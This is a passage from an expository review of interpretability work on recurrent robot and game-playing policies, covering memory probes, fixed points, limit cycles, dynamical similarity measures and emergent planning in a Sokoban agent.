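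A finer version of the probe sorted cube size into eight equal ranges, each about 2 mm wide. Guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. Within five seconds the uncertainty in the classifier's answers had fallen by about 0.9 bits, and it levelled off near 2 bits, the uncertainty among four equally likely ranges. Akkaya and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy stores only as much about the cube as it needs. The levelling off could also come from the classifier, which they trained only on memories from 4.8 seconds into a run, or from the limits of what noisy position estimates reveal.

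They explain the poor result for mass in a similar way. The policy handles the Rubik's cube slowly, so the cube's mass matters less than its size. A second policy, which reorients a plain block by tossing it around, had more information about mass in its memory. However, a toss probably also reveals more about mass than a slow turn does, so the comparison doesn't show whether the second policy's memory held more about mass because the task requires it or because more evidence was available.

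Accuracy also rose with the variety of the training. Among the block-tossing policies, the classifier identified cube size correctly 68 per cent of the time for the policy with the least varied training and 83 per cent for the one with the most. The policies with more varied training had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the increase.

### Erasing the memory and changing the physics

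These results don't show that the policy uses the information the classifier detects. Akkaya and colleagues therefore tested the policy's behaviour in 10,000 simulated trials, where its only task was to flip the cube up to 50 times. The average time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds over the next few. They counted only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials with the hardest cubes would have dropped out of the average early, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to improve.

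Akkaya and colleagues intervened after the 10th and 30th flips. When they erased the policy's memory but kept the physics the same, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When they kept the memory but changed the physics, the policy slowed down and failed more often, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old cube. In a third test, they disabled a random joint of the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy may have locked in some of what it had learned earlier, or may have had less time to adapt to the broken joint.

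Erasing the memory removes knowledge of the physics, but also information about how the cube is moving, which the policy has to keep in memory because it receives positions but not speeds. However, it could recover the speeds within a few steps, so they are a poor explanation for an improvement that takes several flips. Changing the physics also doesn't erase the speed information. Together, the two tests make a good case that the policy learns something about the cube in its hand and acts on it.

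They do not show that the policy acts on the information that the classifier decoded as size. Showing that would take a narrower intervention, such as copying only the part of the memory that carries size from a run with a 50 mm cube into a run with a 65 mm cube. If the policy uses that information, its fingers should close too far. The memory could instead hold something that varies with size, such as how wide a grip has worked so far, just as the block controller's memory could hold a brake coefficient rather than a mass.

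### A navigator that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave their agents even less information. Each agent had to reach a point in a simulated copy of a real house, for instance 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. It received the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point, all without noise. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had no camera or touch sensor, so it could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and not getting as far as expected.

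In houses it had not been trained in, the agent reached its goal 95.1 per cent of the time, but its routes were far from direct. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, counting failures as zero. The agent averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for an agent with a depth camera. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way scored 46 per cent, even with perfect advice about whether to turn left or right at each wall.

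The blind agent depends heavily on its memory, which is also an LSTM. When Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the memory from only the most recent observation, success fell to nearly zero. Performance kept improving as they allowed more observations, up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. Cutting short a trained agent's memory puts it in an unfamiliar situation, so they also trained agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the agents whose memory was cut short after training, but even with 256 steps of memory they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

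Some of the information in the memory is easy to read. A linear probe identified with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96 per cent. To recover the layout of the house, Wijmans and colleagues trained a much larger network, which took the agent's final memory and drew a floor plan of the free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the real one by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when they used the memory of an agent with random weights that they had moved along the same paths. Both agents had the same inputs, so the difference must come from what the trained agent had learned to retain.

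The floor plans come partly from the decoder itself. After the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because corridors have parallel walls. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions need knowledge of typical houses as well as the agent's memory.

### Giving the memory to a second agent

In their most striking test, they checked whether another agent could navigate with the memory. After the first agent had travelled from its start to its goal, they put a second blind agent at the same start and gave it the first agent's final memory. The second agent had the same design but was trained separately to use such memories. Its path efficiency was 85 per cent, about 13 points higher than that of second agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an agent with random weights.

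This 13-point difference is a better measure of the memory's contribution than the 22-point gap between the second agent and the first, because the second agent attempted only routes that the first had completed. The memory was just as useful for travelling back from the goal to the start. In both directions, the second agent cut out detours and crossed areas where the first had never been. On routes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second was on average 32 cm from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 55 cm on the way back.

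The memory is also selective. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict where the agent had been earlier in the episode, and the decoders did worse on positions along detours. This partly explains why the second agent takes shortcuts, since the detours are largely missing from the memory it receives.

It is less clear whether the first agent has a map. The second agent trained for as long as the first, around two billion steps, and could have learned in that time to work out likely shortcuts from a list of useful positions. The memory would then contain enough information to infer a map without being a map itself. Activation patching would avoid this problem because it puts the copied activations back into the same network. Here a different network reads them, so the experiment proves that the information is present and that the second agent can use it, but not that the first agent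 uses it in the same way.

### Why the memory could be decoded

Cube size and house layout both varied between training episodes, and the current observation was not enough to determine either. As with the block whose mass varied, the policy could do well only by keeping that information in memory.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, so that it no longer had to carry the layout in memory. It stopped following walls and learned almost perfect routes (99 per cent efficiency), but it could not reach any goal in a new house. The layout must then have been in its weights, as the mass was for the controller that only ever pushed one block.

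Eyesight has a similar effect, since a camera shows the nearby walls whenever the agent needs them. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor plans from the memory of agents with depth cameras, the trained network beat the random one on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (61.8 against 53.1 per cent) but did slightly worse on overlap (40.1 against 42.9 per cent). They found no convincing evidence of a detailed map. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, did find information in sighted agents about which locations were within reach and whether the target was visible. An agent that can see may need only this more immediate information.

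Robots have since come to rely much more on this kind of inference. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls it implicit estimation, in which the robot uses recent observations and actions to derive a compact description of conditions such as friction or soft ground, without identifying each physical parameter. In *RAPTOR*, for example, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a policy, also called RAPTOR, to control almost any quadrotor. They first trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained a single recurrent network to imitate them all. This network has only 2,084 parameters, but it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, and it adapts to a new one within milliseconds.

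Eschmann and colleagues expect the network to infer only what affects its control, which may be a ratio such as thrust to weight. A 32 g quadrotor and a 2.4 kg quadrotor that can each lift twice their own weight both hover at half of full thrust. If they also respond alike in other ways, a policy that sends commands as a fraction of full thrust need not distinguish them in its memory. A probe for mass could then fail even though the policy has identified everything its control depends on. The probe could also succeed by picking up the ratio instead of mass, if heavier quadrotors in the training set happened to have lower ratios.

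Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, make this ambiguity part of their method. They studied an adaptive quadrotor policy that summarizes the current machine in a short internal vector. Since different physical systems can produce similar flight, they trained a generative model that takes the vector and produces many quadrotor models that fit it, instead of decoding a single set of parameters.

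They then tested whether these models were useful. On quadrotors whose motors responded abnormally, using the models to adjust a higher-level controller, without changing the policy, reduced position errors by 23 per cent and heading errors by 45 per cent compared with fixed settings. The models also closely predicted how sideways errors would develop under random forces. This is a more demanding test than a probe's accuracy, because the decoded models have to predict flight. But it still only tests what the vector encodes about the machine, and doesn't show how the policy turns the vector into motor commands.

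### Reading the memory and changing it

More recent studies intervene on the memory directly. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examines a recurrent agent that normally takes about 250 steps to settle into efficient navigation, but needed only about 50 when it started with the memory of an agent that had already settled. The researchers had previously identified the directions in the memory that correlate most strongly with behaviour. Randomizing these directions before the transfer removed the entire benefit, while the remaining directions did not matter. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes similar interventions.

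Here the memory goes back into the kind of network that produced it, so the result supports a stronger claim than the second agent's shortcuts do. The agent uses the information in those directions. But the researchers selected the directions for their correlation with behaviour, which could arise because a direction encodes the layout, the next turn or a general search strategy. Randomizing the direction would hurt the agent in all three cases.

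A direction that a probe can read also does not necessarily control the content. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a clear example in a language model that tracks whether several files are locked. Probes provided a direction for each file. If that direction controlled the model's record of the file, adding it should have changed only the model's answer about that file. This did not happen in any of 36 combinations of file, layer, strength and probe, and the answers about all the files shifted together. The test covered only one model and one simple kind of edit, and a robot's memory may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to check that editing the encoded cube size does not also change the encoded gravity.

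Information can also be hard to find because the agent keeps it somewhere researchers don't look. The previous section imagined an agent that remembered an object's size by where it stood, and real agents have now done something similar. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes agents that see a circle or a key and must recall which it was after it has dropped out of their short memory. One agent, with access to its last five steps, waited for a different number of steps depending on the cue, so it could later infer the cue from the time. Another had access to only three steps and no signal of time or position. It took a different path for each cue and could then infer the cue from what it had just observed. A probe that recovered the cue from either agent would be detecting the time or a recent observation.

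Even when the information stays in the network, its format may change. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies a drone whose learned navigator is temporarily overridden. A linear probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do badly after the interruption, either because the memory has lost information or because it now encodes the same information differently. The researchers therefore also train a separate probe on the interrupted flights. If that probe succeeds where the first fails, the information has survived. The same check would be useful for the robot hand after a joint breaks, when its memory may enter states that were not in the original classifier's training data.

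### From the cube's size to turning it

Even a perfect reading of the cube's size would leave most of the hand's skill unexplained. The policy sends a command to each of 20 joints every 80 milliseconds, so a four-second flip takes 50 steps and 1,000 joint commands. The finer classifier recovered about one bit of information on the cube's size. That bit may affect how far the fingers close, but it doesn't explain how they roll the cube over without dropping it. An untrained policy would drop the cube even if it received the exact size, mass and gravity at every step.

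Decoding explains more about the navigator than about the hand. Standard algorithms can compute a short route from a floor plan, so someone who knew that the agent had a floor plan and a goal could predict much of what a competent agent would do. No comparable algorithm takes a cube's size and returns the finger movements that turn it. But Wijmans and colleagues do not claim to know how the agent builds its map or what else its memory contains, and the agent follows walls for most of an episode, so it is not just computing the shortest route.

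Akkaya and colleagues got closer to the hand's skill by looking at activity over time. They recorded the 1,024 values of the cell state during a two-minute simulated run and grouped the units that were active together. Four groups stood out, each active during a particular sequence of joint movements. One was active when the hand flipped the cube back towards the palm. When the policy had trouble turning a face, the units normally active during a turn stayed active for much longer. The active group indicates which manoeuvre is in progress, but the groups come from a single run, and nobody tested whether switching them on or off would produce or stop the manoeuvre.

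On the real robot, the cube sometimes slipped during a turn, so the whole cube rotated instead of one face. The policy then rearranged its grip and tried again, usually successfully. Its memory presumably held about the same estimate of the cube's size before and after the slip. Explaining the recovery would require tracking how the memory, the fingers and the cube changed together from the slip to the new grip, which a classifier that reads the memory at one moment cannot do.

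## Walking and navigating controllers studied as dynamical systems

To explain recoveries such as the robot hand's new grip after a slip, researchers can study the rule that determines where the controller's memory goes from any given state, which states it tends toward, and how it responds to a disturbance. The approach comes from neuroscience. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, explain that single neurons in the motor cortex respond to a mixture of movement properties and time, which makes it hard to say what each one computes. Neuroscientists therefore began to treat the activity of a whole population as one moving point, with one coordinate per neuron, and to look for the rule that governs its path.

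### Finding a network's fixed points

David Sussillo and Omri Barak published the standard procedure in 2013, in *Opening the Black Box*. It applies to the network's own update rule, $h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))$, so a policy without memory offers nothing to search. The researcher leaves the weights alone, holds the observation at a constant value $o$, usually zero, and measures how far one update moves the memory:

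$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(h, o) - h \rVert^2.$$

An optimiser then changes $h$ to make $q$ as small as possible. If $q$ reaches zero, the memory does not change, so $h$ is a fixed point. If $q$ is tiny but not zero, the memory changes very slowly, and $h$ is called a *slow point*. Each search finds only one point, so researchers start from many states. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000 states that their networks had passed through while judging whether texts were positive or negative.

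The next step is to find out what happens near a fixed point $h^*$. For a small deviation $\delta$, the update is nearly linear:

$$\delta(t+1) \approx J\,\delta(t), \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h^*}.$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix $J$ give the factors by which deviations in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. After 50 steps, a deviation with a factor of 0.9 has shrunk to half a per cent of its original size. With a factor of 0.99, 61 per cent is left, so the network can use that direction to store information for a while. A deviation with a factor above 1 grows. If all the factors are below 1 in size, the fixed point is an attractor, and if some are above and some below, it is a saddle. If the eigenvalues are complex, the deviation also rotates.

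A network with a single unit shows the whole procedure. Let

$$h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t) + o(t)).$$

With $o = 0$ there are three fixed points, at 0 and at about $\pm 0.96$. The slope of the update at a fixed point is $2(1 - h^2)$. This is 2 at 0, where small deviations double at each step, and about 0.17 at $\pm 0.96$, where they shrink to about a sixth. The network can store one bit because its state settles at the outer fixed point with the same sign as its starting value and stays there.

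*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) supports the linear approximation with the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which states that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A direction that stores a value indefinitely needs an eigenvalue of 1, which violates this condition, but the paper reports no major trouble from this in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) raises further objections. Researchers choose by judgement how slow a slow point has to be, the theorem doesn't cover slow points, and no single linear approximation can describe a region that contains a repeating path. The last objection applies to walking, which is a repeating path.

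### When fixed points show what a network remembers

In some agents, the fixed points do show what the memory holds. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, studied a simulated agent that looks for a reward in a square arena of 15 by 15 cells. It senses only the eight cells around it, so most places look the same. Before the agent learned any task, Xu and Barak moved it about at random and trained some networks to encode mainly its position and others to encode mainly which of the four walls it had last met. Another group of networks skipped this stage. Learning the tasks then changed only the output weights.

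Xu and Barak then recorded the memory as the agent moved and let each recorded state relax towards a slow point. In a typical network trained on position, the slow points formed roughly four sheets, one for each wall the agent could have met last, and neighbouring points on a sheet corresponded to neighbouring places in the arena. In a network trained on walls, the slow points formed four separate clusters, one per wall. A network without the first stage had no slow points.

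These structures fit how the agents behaved. Networks trained on walls did better when the arena was stretched, because they could follow rules such as going to a certain wall and turning there. Networks trained on position did better when a bar blocked the way, because they could take new routes around it.

The memory was expected to contain position or walls, because training had required it. A simple regression also measured both across all the networks, with similar results and far less computing. The fixed points also show how the memory keeps its content. A memory made of four separate fixed points returns to the nearest one after a disturbance, and the error disappears. On a sheet of fixed points, a disturbance can move the memory to a neighbouring point that represents a different place, and the error remains until the agent meets another wall.

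### Three fixed points and seven

It is less obvious what fixed points can explain in a walking robot, whose memory keeps changing, than in the arena agent, which has to remember where it is even when it stops. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, looked for fixed points in controllers for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each controller receives the robot's speeds, tilt, joint angles and commanded velocity, and sends a torque to each of 12 joints. Its memory is an LSTM with 128 cells, whose hidden and cell states together contain 256 numbers.

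Training traced the causes of an error back 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for one of the controllers and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for another. Both were trained with random pushes, in any direction, of up to about a quarter of the robot's weight. When Rush and colleagues later pushed them sideways, the 16-step controller reliably withstood about three times the robot's weight in either direction, while the 4-step controller withstood 2.5 times in one direction and 1.5 times in the other. Memory alone doesn't explain the 16-step controller's advantage. A network without memory did better than the 4-step controller, and it did better than both controllers when none of the networks had been trained with pushes.

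The robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle between them with one unstable direction. The fragile one had seven: two attractors, four saddles and one point on the border of stability. With zero sensory input and a command to stand in place, the robust robot balanced without moving its feet, while the fragile one stepped on the spot. Rush and colleagues link the stepping to the fragile controller's more complicated set of fixed points.

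However, the comparison used only one trained network of each kind, and networks with the same training can differ by chance. Nobody changed the fixed points to see whether the stepping would stop. The fixed points also show where the controller's memory would drift if all sensory input stopped, which never happens while a robot is walking. The robust controller's three fixed points lie inside the loop that its memory traces during walking, not on it.

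The single-unit network shows how little this may say about the closed loop. If its observation is held at 1 instead of 0, two of its three fixed points disappear, and only one near 0.99 remains. Now connect it to a body that returns an opposing signal, so that $o = -1.5h$. The loop becomes

$$h(t+1) = \tanh(0.5h(t)).$$

The loop has just one fixed point, at 0, which is stable because deviations from it halve at each step. That point was unstable in the isolated network, and the two points that stored a bit there are gone. Someone who analysed only the isolated network would conclude that the agent remembers one of two things, but it always returns to the same state. Beer avoided this mistake by analysing the whole loop, but a robot with 12 motors and 256 memory values is too large for that.

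### Pushing the memory while the robot walks

Rush and colleagues also disturbed the robust robot's memory while it was walking with its sensors connected. They first found the *principal components* of the memory, the directions in which it varies most. During walking, the first two components trace an ellipse once per stride. The researchers then displaced the memory along the first component at different moments.

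A displacement along the memory's current direction of motion left the gait permanently ahead of or behind its old schedule. The same displacement had almost no effect on the gait when the memory was moving at right angles to it. A displacement along the fourth component had little effect even when it pointed along the motion.

Any stable limit cycle would respond in roughly this way. A state near the cycle can be described by its phase $\varphi$, which is how far round it has got, and its distance $\rho$ from the cycle:

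$$\varphi(t+1) = \varphi(t) + \omega, \qquad \rho(t+1) = \mu\,\rho(t), \qquad |\mu| < 1.$$

A displacement in $\rho$ dies out, but one in $\varphi$ lasts because the cycle has no preferred phase. This pattern confirms that walking is a stable cycle, as expected for a robot that walks. The lasting shift also implies that the memory helps to set the rhythm of the gait. The displacement moved only the memory, not the legs, so if the memory merely followed the legs, sensory input would have pulled it back to their timing.

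The memory isn't the only source of the rhythm, since the senses, the body and the fixed weights are enough to produce steps without it. The abstract of the 2023 paper says that fragile robots keep walking when their memory is set to zero, and treats this as a sign that they depend more on their senses, but the paper doesn't describe such a test. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar one, in which all the memory units were held at their average values over a stride. The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second instead of the commanded 2. This seems to have been the study's most robust controller, trained on both rough ground and pushes, so being able to walk without a working memory probably doesn't mean that a controller is fragile.

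The memory matters much more when something goes wrong. A sideways push of 3.5 times the robot's weight makes the robust robot swing its right hind leg far out to catch itself. If the push comes as the left front and right hind feet land, the robot recovers almost every time. To find the memory units responsible, Rush and colleagues fixed random sets of units at their average values during thousands of such pushes and noted which units were often involved in falls. Seven of the 128 cell units stood out, and fixing only those seven reduced recovery from 100 to 3 per cent, whereas random sets did comparable damage only when they included nearly all the units.

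This is strong evidence that the seven units are needed for recovery. The robot can walk with the whole memory held still, so the falls can't be due to a general breakdown of walking. We don't yet know what information the units carry. Rush and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the memory might track the body's acceleration, which the controller doesn't observe, and noted that decoding would be needed to check. A natural next step would be to train a probe for acceleration and then intervene on only the direction it finds.

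Recovery also depends heavily on the timing of the push. When the push came 200 milliseconds later, in the middle of the gait cycle, the recovery rate fell from 98 to 5 per cent. An auditor who tested only at the earlier moment would greatly overestimate how often the controller recovers.

### Agents that settle into cycles

Limit cycles also appear in agents that don't walk. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Jin Li and colleagues studied agents in mazes and in Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. In the mazes, the agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. Whenever it reaches the goal, it restarts the same maze with its memory intact, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts. After several attempts it repeats the same efficient route, and its memory, a list of 256 or more numbers, traces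 a closed loop, returning to almost exactly the same values each time.

Li and colleagues describe this as a limit cycle in the joint state of agent and world. They found such loops in three types of recurrent network and with two very different training methods. To test whether the loops are stable, they used a *finite-time Lyapunov indicator*. They ran the system twice, the second time with a tiny disturbance, and measured the distance $\delta$ between the two runs. Over $K$ steps, apart from a negligible difference in the divisor, the indicator is

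$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta(t+K)}{\delta(t)}.$$

It is the average rate at which the runs separate. If the disturbance halves every 10 steps, then $\lambda = \log(0.5)/10 \approx -0.07$ per step, and about a thousandth of the disturbance is left after 100 steps. If it doubles every 10 steps, $\lambda$ is about $+0.07$. (Over the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues used, steady halving would shrink a disturbance by a factor of about $10^{30}$, far beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The sign of $\lambda$ is therefore more trustworthy than its exact value.)

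In all three plotted combinations of network, training method and task, trained agents had values concentrated below zero, while untrained networks had positive values. The trained agents' memories also usually returned to their loops after larger disturbances. Recovery took much longer in two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where the agent has to keep reacting to moving enemies or fish.

A negative $\lambda$ is less closely tied to limit cycles than the paper suggests. The paper calls convergence their defining signature, but the walking robot's phase shift is permanent, so its $\lambda$ would approach zero over a long run. The maze differs because a tiny change in memory usually leaves the next move unchanged, at least if the agent always takes its highest-scoring move. The agent then keeps making the same moves at the same times, and the same observations bring its memory back to the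 same phase.

### What the resets contribute

In Li and colleagues' explanation of the cycles, the resets play a large role. Each attempt begins at the same place in the same maze, so an agent with a settled route repeatedly receives the same sequence of observations. If the network also brings different memory states closer together at every step, this repeating input forces the memory into a repeating path. They prove this by showing that a full period of such steps also brings states closer together, so the memory has exactly one state that it returns to after each period.

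A network that has learned nothing can do the same. Take

$$h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + o(t)$$

and let the observation alternate between 1 and 0. Whatever its starting value, $h$ soon alternates between $2/3$ and $4/3$. Any deviation halves at every step, so $\lambda = \log(0.5) \approx -0.69$, ten times as negative as in the earlier example. This network has a stable cycle and passes the Lyapunov test, but it has no skill.

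The comparison with untrained networks doesn't remove the problem. Whether a random network amplifies disturbances depends on the size of its starting weights, and with small enough weights it would damp them, as this one does. An untrained agent also presumably reaches the goal much less often and less regularly, so it doesn't receive the same repeating input. Both differences could contribute to the positive values, along with anything training taught the other agents.

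Li and colleagues use a better test, checking whether a cycle would sustain itself. They recorded the observations from one period of an agent's route and replayed them repeatedly to the same network, starting from 100,000 random memory states. Across these runs, the memory settled into many different stable loops. Most were what they call "ghost orbits", which produce the wrong actions at some point. In the real maze, these actions would lead the agent somewhere else, so the observations would change and the loop would break. Only a few tight groups of loops produced exactly the actions that had generated the observations, and they report finding no such loops in random networks.

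This filter locates the learned part of the cycle more precisely than the Lyapunov test does. Repetition can come from the environment and stability from the network's damping, but the right actions at the right moments have to come from training. The filter does not show how the agent chose this route over a longer one. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only tasks with repeated episodes, and that agents in continuous tasks may settle into fixed points or never settle.

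### Whether similar routes have similar cycles

Li and colleagues also examined whether similar routes have cycles that lie close together. They turned each route into an image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, so the difference between two images roughly measures how far apart the routes are. They represented each cycle by its average memory state over one period. Across many pairs, the correlation between route distances and cycle distances was 0.95 for one type of agent in the mazes, and 0.85 and 0.75 for two types in the game *Jumper*.

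A second method, canonical correlation analysis, identifies matching directions in the two sets of data. Ten pairs of directions had correlations above 0.7. As a control, Li and colleagues generated random memory states that would produce the same actions, and for these the correlations dropped sharply after the third pair. So the network's need to output those actions does not fully explain the match.

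But the average of a cycle doesn't capture its shape. Two loops with the same centre would count as identical even if they differed in size or the memory traced them in opposite directions. The comparison shows that agents on similar routes have similar average memories, which is close to what an ordinary probe would establish.

The control is also weaker than the one in the study of blind navigators, which moved an untrained agent along the same paths as the trained one. The random states here had never received the observations from the agents' paths. Similar routes give similar observations, which even an untrained network might average into similar memories. The transfer test described earlier is better evidence that the agents use this information, because scrambling the matched directions removed the benefit of an experienced agent's memory.

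Even a cycle that passed every test would mainly show that the skill is robust. The damping rate measures how quickly the agent returns to its route after a disturbance, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the memory holds a map of the maze, a list of turns or a rule for following walls. These would lead to different behaviour if someone moved the goal.

### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

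A safety analysis of one controller might apply to another that was trained separately, if the two work in the same way. Comparing them unit by unit doesn't show whether they do, because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other. In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks* (2019), Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared many recurrent networks trained on the same simple tasks. The geometry of the activity varied with the type of network, but the number and arrangement of the fixed points, and the dynamics near them, were often the same.

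Li and colleagues saw something similar when they gave three types of network the same game level. The memory loops looked alike, though they judged this by eye. They suggest that the task imposes the common shape. If so, a resemblance between two networks may reflect the maze more than how either network solves it.

*Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (DSA), which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts a number on the resemblance. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, explain the method and criticise it. The first step is to describe each network by a list of measurements, for instance its recent states, and to fit a matrix that predicts the next list from the current one. A long enough list can make a nonlinear system nearly linear in this sense. The result is a matrix $F$ for one network and $G$ for the other. DSA then looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that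 brings them closest together:

$$d(F, G) = \min_{Q}\,\lVert G - QFQ^{-1} \rVert.$$

A small distance is supposed to mean that the networks have the same dynamics in different coordinates. The exact version of this idea is *conjugacy*. Two systems $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling $r$ of their states satisfies $r(f(x)) = g(r(x))$, so updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating.

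Godara and colleagues show that DSA can be wrong in both directions. A relabelling may stretch or skew the space, and no rotation can undo that. For example, take

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$F$ and $G$ both have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and skewing the axes turns one into the other, so they describe the same dynamics. But $F$ is symmetric and $G$ is not, and rotation can't change that, so DSA reports a difference. Some other systems have matching operators even though no relabelling of their states connects them, and DSA can't tell these apart. So neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two networks compute in the same way.

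As an alternative, Godara and colleagues search only for alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. Their method recognised pairs of simple one-variable systems that they had deliberately made conjugate, where DSA often failed. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the right one, and nobody knows the right family for two robot controllers. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns a smooth, possibly curved relabelling instead.

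The results also depend on the researcher's choices. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) used lists of 33 past states, each 6 steps apart, after a manual search for good settings. Each list spans nearly all of the 200 steps analysed. Other settings changed the size of the results but not the overall pattern.

Embodied agents pose a further difficulty because even a perfect test of conjugacy can miss differences between their controllers. Suppose one controller pushes a block of mass 4 with the force $-4x - 8v$, and another pushes a block of mass 1 with $-x - 2v$. Both blocks accelerate at $-x - 2v$, so they move identically from the same initial position and velocity. Comparing the two closed loops would find no difference, although training has fitted one controller to a block four times as heavy. Swapping the blocks exposes the difference,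 because one controller then overshoots and the other brakes too hard.

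## A puzzle-solving agent whose planning procedure was traced

A controller's fixed points and cycles describe how its memory changes, but not which connections cause the changes. Researchers have traced many of these connections down to the weights in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has no built-in planner, but it learned to keep a plan in its memory that grows over time and guides its moves. This work is the strongest evidence that circuit methods can find a procedure, not just stored facts.

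### A network laid out like its board

A Sokoban player can push boxes one at a time but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

Programs that look ahead in such games usually contain a model of the game and a search procedure. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a general-purpose network with neither, using only reward, to see whether it would learn to plan by itself. The network, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of LSTM layers whose memory has the same layout as the board. The version that later researchers studied most closely has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square. The values of one of these numbers across all squares form a *channel*, which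 can be drawn as a map of the board.

The network updates its channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute the new value at a square from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours. The same weights apply everywhere on the board. All three layers update three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a *tick*.

The agent plays better when it is made to stand still at the start of a level, which gives it extra ticks of computation. For the network discussed below under channels and kernels, six of these "thinking steps" raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and of hard levels from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent. This suggests planning, but it doesn't show what the network computes during those steps.

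### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the plan. They trained their own DRC and labelled every square with the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent did later in the episode, so a probe that predicts them predicts the agent's future behaviour.

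Each probe saw only the 32 numbers at one square and had 160 weights. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy would have been misleading because "never" is the right answer for most squares. In the second layer, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for each direction of box push and 0.82 to 0.83 for each direction of the agent's own steps. A probe that saw the contents of the square instead of the 32 numbers scored zero for three directions of box push and 0.31 for the fourth. Also showing it the surrounding squares raised its scores only to about 0.4.

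A probe with 160 weights that takes input from one square can compute little itself, unlike the large decoder that produced the blind navigator's floor plans. The probe cannot work out a route across the board, so the Sokoban network must have done so.

The plan is also tied to places on the board rather than to time steps. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but predicted only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

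Drawing the decoded directions as arrows after each tick shows how the plan develops. Chains of arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they meet. Sometimes the first chain follows a short route that is impossible, for instance because the agent cannot get behind the box. Those arrows then disappear and a longer route replaces them. The plan also changed when the researchers put a new wall across it. Removing a wall to open a shortcut changed the plan on some boards but not on others.

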